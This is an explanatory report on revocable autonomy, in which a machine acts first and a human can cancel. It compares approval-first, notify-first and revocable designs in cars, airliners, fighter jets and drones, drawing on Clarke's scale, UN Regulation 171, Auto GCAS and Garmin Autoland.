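# Revocable autonomy in robots and vehicles: machines that act first while a human can cancel

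## What revocable autonomy means

In revocable autonomy, a machine decides, acts and tells a person what it is doing, and the person can then interrupt, suspend or cancel the action. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and researcher on information technology and its regulation, named this arrangement in *Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished it from designs in which the person has a say before the machine acts and designs in which the person has no say. The choice among these designs comes up wherever machines act on the physical world, including in aircraft, cars, drones, industrial robots and defensive weapons.

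Suppose a car driving itself on a motorway comes up behind a slow lorry. The person in the driver's seat is its supervisor, who holds any power to veto or cancel its actions. In an approval-first design, the car recommends moving to the faster lane but stays behind the lorry until the supervisor presses a button. In a notify-first design, the car announces the lane change, waits a few seconds (the veto window), and then changes lanes unless the supervisor vetoes it. In a revocable design, the car tells the supervisor as it starts to move over, and the supervisor can cancel the manoeuvre while it is under way. With full autonomy, the car changes lanes and the supervisor cannot prevent or interrupt it.

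If the supervisor is daydreaming and does nothing, the approval-first car is still behind the lorry a minute later, while the other three cars have changed lanes. If the supervisor is paying attention and objects, the notify-first car is still in its own lane when the objection arrives, but the revocable car is already partly across the line.

### Clarke's seven steps

Clarke arranges these possibilities, and some more modest ones, on a scale that pairs what the machine does with what the human still does.

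| Step | The machine | The human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does nothing | Acts |
| 2 | Analyses the options | Decides among them |
| 3 | Advises on the options | Decides among them |
| 4 | Recommends an action | Approves or rejects it |
| 5 | Gives notice of an impending action | Overrides or vetoes it |
| 6 | Acts and informs | Interrupts, suspends or cancels the action |
| 7 | Acts | Does nothing |

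Clarke classes steps 1 to 4 as decision support and steps 5 to 7 as decision systems. Under the threshold test he uses to separate them, a machine does not have autonomy if it recommends an action but cannot proceed until a human accepts the recommendation.

That verdict sounds odd for a car that steers itself all day and asks only before changing lanes. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) helps explain it by separating self-sufficiency, which is how far a machine can work without outside help, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. The car is very self-sufficient, but it has no self-directedness over lane changes, and Clarke's test checks for self-directedness.

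The traffic alert and collision avoidance system on airliners is at step 4 for a more mechanical reason. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, explains that it predicts mid-air collisions and gives pilots an instruction such as "climb, climb, climb". Pilots should begin the climb within five seconds, though they may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. As Inagaki describes it, the system has no connection to the flight controls that would let it start a climb, so it fails Clarke's test however urgent its instructions are.

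At step 5 the machine has decided what to do and tells the human that it will act unless the human vetoes. Clarke calls this overridable autonomy; a plainer name is notify-first. He requires that the human have both the opportunity and the capacity to prevent the action. He does not explain the two terms, but they are separate requirements. If a car warns its supervisor only half a second before it swerves, the supervisor has no opportunity to use the veto button, even if it works. Ten seconds' warning would provide the opportunity, but the supervisor would still lack the capacity if the button were broken.

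Step 6 is revocable autonomy, and Clarke attaches the same two conditions to it. In his wording, the machine informs the human that the action "has been taken", and the human can then interrupt it. Since a finished action cannot be interrupted, the definition fits only actions that last for a while, where "taken" can mean "begun". Examples include a lane change, a drone's flight to a new position and the swing of a robot arm across a factory cell. Dropping a parcel from a drone does not fit, because the drop cannot be undone once the clamp opens. A drone that drops first and reports afterwards has full autonomy over the drop, even if its maker calls the design revocable.

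On Clarke's scale the human can interrupt, suspend or cancel, but the definition includes only interrupting. Clarke doesn't define the three verbs, and they could be quite different commands for a car halfway across a lane marking. Interrupting might only stop the sideways movement, leaving the car astride the line. Suspending implies that the car can resume later, and cancelling, to be of much use, has to return the car to its original lane. Which command leaves a given machine somewhere safe is a separate engineering question.

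Full autonomy, at step 7, means that no human has an opportunity to prevent the action. The border with step 6 is less clear than it looks in the table. A machine might report everything it does to a person who has no working means of stopping it. By Clarke's definitions that machine has full autonomy, because the person can't prevent its actions. A machine that a person can stop, but that doesn't report its actions, is harder to classify. Ordinary cruise control, for example, adjusts the throttle without announcing each adjustment, and a tap on the brake pedal cancels it. It doesn't meet Clarke's condition that revocable autonomy include informing the human, but the driver can plainly intervene. Such a machine is revocable only by someone who notices what it is doing, so it gives people less control than revocable autonomy as Clarke describes it, but more than full autonomy.

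Clarke uses "revocable autonomy" in two ways. In the body of his article, it covers steps 5 and 6 together, and he predicts that passenger aircraft will not be allowed to go beyond them. In his table of definitions, it means step 6 alone, and step 5 has its own name. The broad use doesn't distinguish a machine that waits before it moves from one that acts first, which is what a supervisor most needs to know. From here on, this report therefore uses the narrow sense, in which the machine acts first. Clarke's terms also fit defensive weapons well enough, but he excluded warfare from his article, so applying them there goes beyond his intended scope.

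### Where the power to cancel came from

The oldest of the models that Clarke credits comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. According to Johnson and colleagues, the two engineers thought a completely autonomous robot was beyond the technology of the day, and they proposed levels of automation as a way of getting some of the benefit without one. The original table ran to three pages. Later authors usually reproduce a condensed list, in which the computer:

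1. offers no assistance;
2. offers a complete set of alternatives;
3. narrows them down to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out the suggestion if the human approves;
6. allows the human a restricted time to veto before it acts;
7. acts, then necessarily informs the human;
8. informs the human only if asked;
9. informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to;
10. decides everything and ignores the human.

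Level 7 looks like Clarke's step 6, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't carry the same power to cancel. Johnson and colleagues listed the functions from which Sheridan and Verplank built the levels in their 1978 table: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. Johnson and colleagues find it strange that the list has no function for stopping, because in the original description of level 6 the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". They call the omission an apparent oversight and suggest that it may result from the simplification involved in thinking in levels.

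Another explanation is at least as plausible. Sheridan and Verplank's title for the table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". A human can approve or veto such a small step beforehand and hear about it afterwards, but cannot intervene during it. Clarke's step 6 makes sense only for longer actions, so it did not fit a scale for elemental steps.

The power to cancel an action in progress looks like a later addition to the 1978 levels. It is less clear whether Clarke was the first to add it, since he says that he drew on several models and relied on other authors' interpretations of the 1978 levels. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021), which concerns software that builds statistical models, contains a five-level scale that includes a similar level. At that level, the system executes automatically and reports progress as well as results to the human, who "can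 intervene anytime". The progress reports matter because a person who hears only about results learns of the action too late to interrupt it.

The condensed list also changed level 6, replacing "plenty of time to stop it" with "a restricted time to veto", so what read as an assurance to the human now reads as a limit. The level number alone doesn't establish what the human could do, or when, so anyone who meets a "level 6" or "level 7" system in the older literature should check both.

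### Consent, exception and the loop

Other fields have their own words for the same designs, and the words line up with Clarke's steps only roughly.

| Design | Clarke's step | Nearest level in the condensed 1978 list | Aviation term | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-first | 4 | 4 and 5 | Management by consent | In the loop |
| Notify-first | 5 | 6 | Management by exception | On the loop |
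| Revocable | 6 | 7, with a power to cancel added | Management by exception | On the loop |
| Full autonomy | 7 | 10, and 7 to 9 where nobody can cancel | None | Out of the loop |

Aviation researchers call it management by consent when the automation acts only after the pilot agrees, and management by exception when it acts unless the pilot overrides it. Management by exception covers both a car that gives a few seconds' notice of a manoeuvre and a car that has already begun one. Findings about it may therefore concern vetoes, cancellations or a mixture of the two, and readers have to check each experiment's set-up to know which.

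Writers on weapons often describe human control in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must authorise each action, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and a human out of the loop can do neither. "On the loop" blurs the same distinction as "management by exception". "In the loop" is even looser, because many people use it for any human involvement. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* describes the human as "not in the loop" only at the top level of its scale, which implies that someone who can only intervene is still in the loop. A manufacturer who promises a human in the loop could therefore mean that someone must approve every action or only that someone can press a stop button.

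"Override" also has more than one meaning. In Clarke's vocabulary, a human overrides an action before it starts. Inagaki mentions a "supervisory override" on some aircraft, in which the pilot adds force to the controls because the autopilot's manoeuvre seems unsatisfactory. The autopilot keeps flying, so the two carry out the manoeuvre together and neither cancels anything.

The engineering body SAE publishes levels of driving automation that run from 0 (none) to 5 (full). *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) summarises them as depending on how much of the driving the car does and whether a human must supervise continuously or take control back when needed. The levels do not specify who makes the final decision on a single manoeuvre, so a car that needs constant supervision could ask before a lane change, announce it, or simply begin.

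Most of these vocabularies put the human and the machine at opposite ends of a single scale. Ben Shneiderman considers this a mistake. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he calls the ten levels "mind-limiting" and puts the degree of automation and the degree of human control on separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. Revocable autonomy is an obvious candidate for doing so, since the machine does all the work and the human can still call it off. It is one step from full autonomy on Clarke's scale, but the two could be far apart on Shneiderman's axes, provided that the human's control works in practice.

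Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels are even in order. A computer that only fetches options may decide the outcome if it filters them and the human has no other way of learning what they are, even though it seems to have less power than a computer that selects among them. Approval-first designs can have this problem. A supervisor who sees "change to the faster lane?" and no alternative has the formal power to consent, but the software has already largely made the choice.

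### Autonomy by layer

Steps on the scale describe individual functions, not a whole aircraft or car. Clarke treats autonomy as something people grant function by function, and he sorts an aircraft's functions into layers. In the lowest layer, the aircraft holds its attitude (its orientation to the vertical) and its angle to the wind. From the pilot's point of view, this may simply happen. Above that, the aircraft adjusts its controls to keep heading for a destination a human has set or, if it is a helicopter-like drone, to stay over one spot. Manoeuvring to avoid a collision is higher again, followed by automatic take-off and landing, and by the decision some drones make about where to come down when they lose contact with their pilot. In 2019, Clarke found that machines seldom if ever decided the mission's objective or when to take off.

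Clarke assigns the most machine autonomy, step 7 on his scale, to the lowest layer, because corrections there may have to come too fast for conscious human involvement. He assigns the least to the top layer, where decisions involve ambiguity and conflicts of value that he thinks machines cannot handle. Steps 5 and 6 suit some of the functions in between. An aircraft can therefore stabilise itself with full autonomy and choose its route with revocable autonomy, while a human alone decides where it is going and why.

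The allocation can shift during a flight as well. Inagaki's example is lateral navigation, which steers the aircraft left and right, and vertical navigation, which controls climb and descent. Pilots usually handle both during take-off. During the climb, they may keep lateral navigation and hand vertical navigation to the automation. They often hand over both during the cruise and may take back either one during descent.

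Designers may also delay informing the human. Inagaki describes airliners in which the bell for an engine fire during take-off stays silent until the aircraft has reached a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until a set time has passed after the speed at which the crew must commit to flying. The sensors have detected the fire, but the designers delay the alarm to avoid distracting the crew at the worst moment. This is sensible, and it shows that the description "acts and informs" can hide a second design decision about when and how much the human is told.

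The lane change also involves several levels of action. The car makes many small steering corrections during it, and no supervisor could approve or cancel them one by one. The lane change as a whole may be revocable, and the passenger chooses the destination. Johnson and colleagues note that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. With a broad enough definition of the task, almost any machine also counts as revocable, because somebody can eventually switch it off. Calling a vehicle revocable therefore means little unless its maker specifies which action a human can cancel.

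### Revocations and takeover requests

Control can also pass back to the human through a takeover request, in which the machine decides on the switch and signals the human to take control, perhaps because the lane markings have disappeared. A revocation starts with the human instead. Inagaki uses "trading of control" for arrangements in which a human and a computer take turns at a function, and treats who decides on the switch as a separate and important question.

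Takeover requests and the power to revoke protect against different failures. A takeover request works only if the machine detects that it is in trouble. A car that mistakes an unsafe gap in traffic for a safe one will not request a takeover, so a human must be able to cancel the lane change even if the car's takeover requests are otherwise good. That power is little help if the supervisor doesn't notice the mistake, and the car may give no sign of it.

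Five years before he published the seven-step scale, Clarke (2014) proposed in *What Drones Inherit from Their Ancestors* that drones should detect the boundary conditions of their operation and hand control back to humans, and that humans should have the means to revoke any authority they have delegated to a drone. Revoking authority goes further than cancelling a single action, which he wrote of in 2019. If a supervisor cancels one lane change, the car can try another a minute later unless the supervisor also switches off automatic lane changes. A machine can let people cancel single actions without letting them revoke its authority, or the reverse.

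Clarke added a condition for work that only a robot can do. Because a human cannot take over such work, he asked that a human decision-maker be able to choose to do without the function altogether. A person can therefore revoke a machine's action without being able to do the machine's job. For example, someone in a distant control room can cancel a car's lane change without being able to steer the car, as long as the car can manage without changing lanes.

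## The case for announcing an action before taking it

When a machine announces an action before taking it, a supervisor who vetoes it in time has nothing to undo. If the action is a lane change, the driver coming up behind in the faster lane never has to brake. A revocable car that has begun to move over has to return to its lane, which can also go wrong. Announcing first matters more when an action is harder to reverse. If a drone announces that it will drop a parcel in ten seconds, a person who sees a child underneath can stop it, but cancelling after the parcel is released would be too late. For an instantaneous action, notify-first gives the machine the most freedom it can have while a human keeps any control.

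The notice also tells the supervisor what the machine is about to do, which can be hard to find out otherwise. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) reviewed research on airliner cockpits and concluded that automated systems often tell pilots a lot about what they are doing but little about why. One of his examples is the flight management computer, which holds the planned route and its altitude restrictions. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some of these computers delete the restrictions, because their designers assumed that the pilot would want to plan a new descent. That is reasonable if the new runway means landing in the opposite direction, but if it is parallel to the old one, air traffic controllers still expect the aircraft to meet the restrictions. Pilots don't expect the deletion, so they often don't check for it. A message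 beforehand would give them a chance to refuse it.

Olson also recounts the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Air traffic control had cleared the crew to fly directly to Rozo. The crew entered "R", which the computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned almost right round while descending among mountains, and nearly a minute passed before the crew realised. It then hit the terrain. The computer could not detect that an instruction to turn away from the destination was odd. Advance notice would have given the crew a chance to catch the mistake before the aircraft turned, though they were under considerable time pressure and might not have taken the notice in.

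Correcting an action that has already begun can also be slow. Olson cites a study of pilots flying airliners with computerised cockpits, in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding the automation came from reprogramming it, not from taking manual control. A pilot who rejects a plan before it starts may have to do the same reprogramming, but meanwhile the aircraft continues with a plan the pilot has already accepted.

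Approval-first designs share all these advantages, but notify-first designs also require less work from the supervisor. Suppose a car plans 40 lane changes on a long drive, and one of them is a mistake. An attentive supervisor prevents the mistake in either car, but has to answer 40 requests in the approval-first car and veto only once in the notify-first car. If the supervisor falls asleep at the start, the approval-first car makes none of the lane changes and the notify-first car makes all 40, including the mistake. Much of the research on giving people a say beforehand studied approval-first designs, so its findings apply to notify-first designs only to the extent that supervisors take in the announcements and veto the bad actions.

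### What pilots prefer and how operators perform

In a survey of 206 airline pilots, most of the support went to management by consent, the approval-first design, which pilots strongly preferred to management by exception and full automation. Their main reason was most often control. Their preferences shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical.

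Pilots' willingness to let automation act without asking first is easy to understand for unimportant tasks but more troubling under pressure. Olson's review found that most breakdowns in coordination between pilots and automation occur when workload and time pressure are high and the situation is unfamiliar. Pilots therefore seem most willing to give up the request for consent in some of the conditions where they are most likely to miss an error. This isn't necessarily a bad choice, since answering requests also takes attention. But a design that stops asking for consent when the pilot is busy, and instead acts unless the pilot objects, may remove a check when the pilot most needs it.

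In the same survey, 78.2% of the pilots said automation had surprised them at some point. That supports announcing actions in advance, although the figure doesn't show how often the surprises happened or whether a notice would have prevented them. Many pilots also said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult or both. If a veto is too difficult to use, wrong actions go ahead, and if it is too easy, a careless touch can block a correct one.

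The survey doesn't settle the choice between notify-first and revocable designs, because management by exception covers both. It shows that the pilots like to be asked, but not whether they would rather be told about an action ten seconds before it starts or as it starts.

There is also some evidence that operators perform better when the machine has to ask before acting. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) on how many simulated remotely operated vehicles one person could control successfully while searching for targets. They varied the level of automation and the fidelity of the decision aid that advised the operator. Operators performed clearly better under management by consent, in which the machine has to ask, than under manual control or management by exception.

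This result counts against notify-first designs. It suggests that some automation helps an operator with several vehicles, but helps less when it can proceed without an answer. Operators may examine a proposal more carefully when nothing will happen until they respond. If so, the extra benefit comes from requiring an answer, and notify-first designs remove that requirement to save the operator work.

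### Consent without understanding

Requiring a person to answer a proposal doesn't guarantee that they understand it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios, each with a different conflict, while responding to a series of clearances from air traffic control. In some scenarios the clearance contained incompatible goals, and in others it was sound but the automated flight deck systems implemented it inappropriately. The pilots could reject what the machine proposed, so the experiment tested whether they would see a reason to do so.

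The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so they let the machine go ahead. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation implemented the clearance, and they were most likely to miss those conflicts when the automation did more than they expected. The deleted altitude restrictions are an example, because the pilot asks only for a new runway but also loses the descent profile. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the systems combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do next.

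Olson's review helps explain how an alert pilot can approve something wrong. Pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved from scanning all their instruments to checking particular indications that the system is doing what they expect. These checks show whether an expected change has happened, but pilots can easily miss an additional one. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

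He also describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that automatically loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers. Pilots using it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or in the wrong direction. Some tried to diagnose a faulty autopilot, although it was doing what the clearance required.

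None of these experiments compared approval-first with notify-first on the same errors. But if pilots miss conflicts when the machine waits for their approval, they seem unlikely to catch more when they can let a notice pass without responding. The findings also suggest that a notice would be more useful if it included changes the pilots didn't ask for, such as "runway changed, altitude restrictions about to be deleted" instead of only "runway changed," which they already know.

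### Silence as permission

The main weakness of notify-first is that silence counts as permission. A supervisor may say nothing because the action looks right, or because the phone rang, they misread the message or they were still deciding. The machine acts in every case, so a supervisor who is absent or overloaded in effect approves every action announced during that time.

Even an attentive supervisor may need time to decide whether an objection is justified. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this problem with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using a proposed system that would give aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and have controllers manage only the exceptions. They call management by exception a dilemma in their subtitle. A veto window limits the time for deciding, and a supervisor who is still undecided when it closes has in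 effect agreed to the action.

One reply is to lengthen the window. Ten seconds instead of three would help a supervisor who has to finish another task before looking at the notice, but not one who is asleep. Waiting can also make an action unsafe, since a gap in traffic that was safe when the car announced its move may close before the window ends. A longer window therefore works best for non-urgent actions in slowly changing surroundings, such as a drone's choice of route over empty farmland.

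Designers could instead require the supervisor to acknowledge the notice without having to approve the action. This would confirm that somebody had received the message. But a machine that waits for the acknowledgement is close to an approval-first machine, and it brings back the extra work that notify-first was supposed to save. If the machine acts without waiting, the acknowledgement creates a record but gives little protection. Olson and Sarter's study of pilots also shows that people can respond to a proposal without noticing what is wrong with it.

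Announcing only consequential actions is a better response to overload, because fewer notices then compete for the person's attention. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Cummings and colleagues in which one person supervised a network of unmanned vehicles while an automated planner revised the plans at one of three rates. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and worse overall performance. The pilots' greater tolerance for management by exception in less critical tasks also supports this approach.

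However, designers have to decide in advance which actions are consequential enough to announce, and they can get this wrong. The designers of the flight management computer presumably considered deleting altitude restrictions routine. Announcing some actions but not others can also confuse the supervisor. Porat and colleagues describe a simulation with unmanned aircraft in which Calhoun and colleagues found better performance when two closely linked tasks had the same level of automation, which reduced confusion about the system's mode. If a car announces lane changes but not exits, a supervisor who hears nothing may wrongly conclude that the car is staying on the motorway. A workable system would have to choose which actions to announce by a rule that supervisors can remember.

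None of these replies fully solves the problem of a supervisor who isn't paying attention at all. The machine needs a way to check that the supervisor is watching before it treats silence as permission, and current rules for cars are meant to provide one.

### UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems (SAE level 2), which continuously help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible for the car and must supervise it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers the regulation, and carmakers use it to get their vehicles approved in the countries that apply it.

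The original version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect on 22 September 2024. It mentioned manoeuvres that the car starts itself but had no provisions for approving them. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules, records a later amendment that removed these references to prevent misreading. The main change was a package called the 01 series. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), it was meant to allow these manoeuvres, as well as cars that skip some requests to keep hands on the wheel. The United Nations (2025) notified countries that the package had become binding on 26 September 2025, after six months without objections.

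The amended text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), puts three ways of starting a manoeuvre side by side.

| Type of manoeuvre | What has to happen first | If an attentive driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver expressly commands it, without a prompt from the car | The car doesn't start it |
| Driver-confirmed | The car proposes it and the driver confirms | The car doesn't start it |
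| System-initiated | The car notifies the driver early enough to react | The car starts it |

Driver-confirmed manoeuvres are approval-first, and system-initiated manoeuvres are notify-first. These general rules classify a manoeuvre by how it starts, so a lane change could fall into any category, depending on which feature the manufacturer has built and had approved. It needs the driver's confirmation only if the car uses a driver-confirmed feature.

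Under the text, manufacturers should aim for a system that starts a confirmed manoeuvre only if the target lane is clear and the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. This is a sensible protection, because conditions can change after the driver confirms. A notify-first car needs the same check at the end of its veto window.

The regulation also combines notice with a power to cancel. The car must let the driver safely override or deactivate the system at any time, and the manufacturer must allow for the driver's reaction time so that intervening is safe even mid-manoeuvre. A system-initiated lane change is therefore notify-first until the car begins to move over and revocable from then on. A driver who misses the notice can still cancel the lane change, though the car may already be across the lane marking.

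Because a silent driver may not be paying attention, the regulation requires the car to check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. The car may not start any manoeuvre if it detects that the driver has disengaged, or while it is warning the driver about disengagement. It can treat silence after an announcement as permission, but if the driver keeps ignoring its warnings, it must take this as evidence that nobody is supervising and brake to a complete stop.

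This arrangement is much better than a veto window alone, but it leaves a gap. According to the regulation's introduction, the monitoring looks for physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road. A driver who is looking ahead but thinking about something else can pass the check, and the car will treat that driver's silence as permission. The driver's hands can also be off the wheel if the system has suspended its hands-on requests. In that case, manufacturers must assume that the driver needs at least one second to respond to an alert and take hold of the wheel, unless they can show that specific measures keep the car controllable.

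UNECE says system-initiated manoeuvres should be designed to follow national traffic rules, but accepts that full compliance may be impossible because the rules are so varied and complex. It relies on the driver's continuous involvement to compensate. The driver therefore has to judge whether an announced lane change is legal as well as safe in the time the notice allows.

While the rules were still in development, Mütze (2024) warned in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, written for the European Transport Safety Council, that cars could change lanes without the driver's consent but leave the driver responsible for any collision. He argued for prohibiting both hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes. His objection is strongest when the driver never took in the notice. A driver who sees the notice and lets the lane change proceed has had a real say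 in it, even though the car started it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a forthcoming 02 series of amendments that addresses system-initiated manoeuvres on roads other than highways and strengthens driver monitoring. The regulation defines highways as roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, so a driver elsewhere has more to check before letting an announced manoeuvre go ahead. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the responsible UN committee adopted the amendments in June 2026. If countries again get six months to object, the amendments cannot bind them before December 2026, and the 01 series remains the current text until then.

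At a UN working party session in January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but had reservations about the draft because he thought more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these assistance systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had done evaluations or surveys before adopting the amendments. The chair of the task force that drafted them replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one. The working party's chair said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations.

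## The case for acting first and letting a human cancel

A veto window delays correct actions as well as wrong ones. If a car waits five seconds before each of 40 lane changes, and only one is a mistake, it spends more than three minutes waiting, almost all of it before correct lane changes. This delay matters little on a quiet motorway, but it matters far more when an action is useful only if it happens at once. A car doing 50 km/h covers almost 70 metres in five seconds, so if it waited that long for a veto before braking for a child, it would usually brake too late.

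Avoiding this delay is the main reason to prefer a revocable design to a notify-first one. Reducing overload is a weaker reason. Both designs send one message per action, so a supervisor overloaded by one would probably be overloaded by the other.

A veto before the action is easier to give up when a late cancellation still prevents most of the harm. Suppose a delivery drone sets off for the wrong field at 10 metres per second. If its supervisor notices and cancels the flight after 30 seconds, the drone has flown 300 metres and wastes about a minute of battery going out and back. A veto before takeoff would have saved that minute, but waiting for one would also have delayed every correct flight.

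Some actions are also easier to judge once they have started. If a car's sensors have missed a motorcycle, its lane-change message won't warn the supervisor about it, but a supervisor who feels the car drifting towards the motorcycle has an obvious reason to cancel. Supervisors can still be slow to react, though, as the crew was before the Cali crash.

The case for acting first is therefore strongest when waiting can do great harm and a mistaken start does little. A system that pulls fighter jets out of dives meets both conditions.

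### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. They can happen when a hard turn makes a pilot black out or lose track of which way is up, or when a busy pilot concentrates on a target for too long.

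The laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes, and it entered service on F-16s in late 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how it works:

1. The system uses precise navigation data and the aircraft's known performance to predict where the aircraft is going.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, which the aircraft carries on board.
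3. If it predicts a collision, it holds off until the last instant at which it can still prevent one.
4. It then rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
5. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the system.

The collision avoidance system's design priorities, in order, are to do no harm, not to impede the pilot and to prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighter units, says the system should activate only when it has to. Preventing collisions ranks last because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would itself be dangerous and would give them a reason to switch it off.

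These priorities also explain why the system triggers so late. An earlier trigger would interrupt many dives that the pilot was about to end anyway. The system therefore gives the pilot every chance to recover and acts only when a crash is otherwise probable. It intervenes then, even at the risk of spoiling a manoeuvre unnecessarily, because failing to do so could kill the pilot.

An approval-first version would fail the pilots who most need it, because an unconscious pilot can't approve anything. A notify-first version is more plausible, because it would treat an unconscious pilot's silence as permission and could still pull up at the last instant if it gave notice earlier. However, a jet descending at 200 metres per second loses a kilometre of height in five seconds, so a notice five seconds before the last instant would appear during many ordinary dives. Pilots might get into the habit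 of vetoing it, and sooner or later one could veto a recovery that was needed.

One pilot the system saved was a trainee with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron who blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up. The trainee then regained consciousness and pulled harder, adding to the recovery instead of cancelling it. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the trainee later met the squadron that had tested the system.

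For the few seconds that the trainee was unconscious, the system was fully autonomous in practice, because nobody on board could cancel the recovery. The override protects a pilot who is alert and knows that the system is wrong, perhaps because its map or position is wrong. It has to work under pressure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed when their crews could not overcome MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

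The override also creates a risk of wrongful revocation, in which a human cancels a correct action. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) names spatial disorientation as the most common cause of the dangerous attitudes from which the system had saved aircraft. A disoriented pilot may feel sure that the aircraft is the right way up when it isn't, so a correct recovery could feel like a malfunction. The pilot can tell from the 5 g pull that the system has acted, but not why.

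The counts of saved aircraft differ slightly. The Air Force Safety Center had counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s, The Aviationist reported in April 2022. The F-22 events took place in 2016, 2020 and 2021, but Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* regards only one as a completely confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and a company executive quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the same figures as minimums.

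Even the lowest count is good evidence that acting first saves lives, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would otherwise crash. The counts leave out unnecessary recoveries, so they don't measure how well the system meets its first two priorities. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind, but the laboratory helped develop it. Other services seem convinced, and the US Navy will begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

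### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland is an emergency system for small civil aircraft that chooses an airport, flies there and lands. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. A pilot can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

Its first use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the system then engaged itself. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were still able to fly, but they chose to leave it on, and it landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver.

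This is an almost pure example of revocable autonomy. The system acted first, and the two pilots could have cancelled the action but decided not to. Low cabin pressure can impair pilots' judgement before they notice anything wrong, so the system has good reason not to wait for their permission. The flight to the airport took many minutes, and the pilots could have taken over during most of it.

The crew's decision was easier because Autoland acted first. They could watch it fly and cancel if they disliked what they saw, instead of having to decide in the first moments of the emergency whether to trust it. However, a single landing with two capable pilots on board isn't enough to show how reliable Autoland is, or that pilots would take over if it chose badly.

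### One operator with four aircraft

A military operator supervising several drones has more to attend to than a pilot in one cockpit. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested how much the computer should do for such an operator. They divided 12 participants evenly among four levels of automation. Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes.

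| Level | What the computer did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets and times in a table | The operator |
| Passive | Showed the same information on a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested delaying particular targets | The operator |
| Super active | Showed the timeline and carried out arming and firing | The computer, unless the operator vetoed |

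The researchers call the super active level management by exception. Up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, a box with a countdown appeared, and the operator could use it to veto the action. The level was therefore notify-first, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about cancelling an action already under way. It is relevant to the case for revocable designs mainly because it measured what happens when machines have to wait for a busy person.

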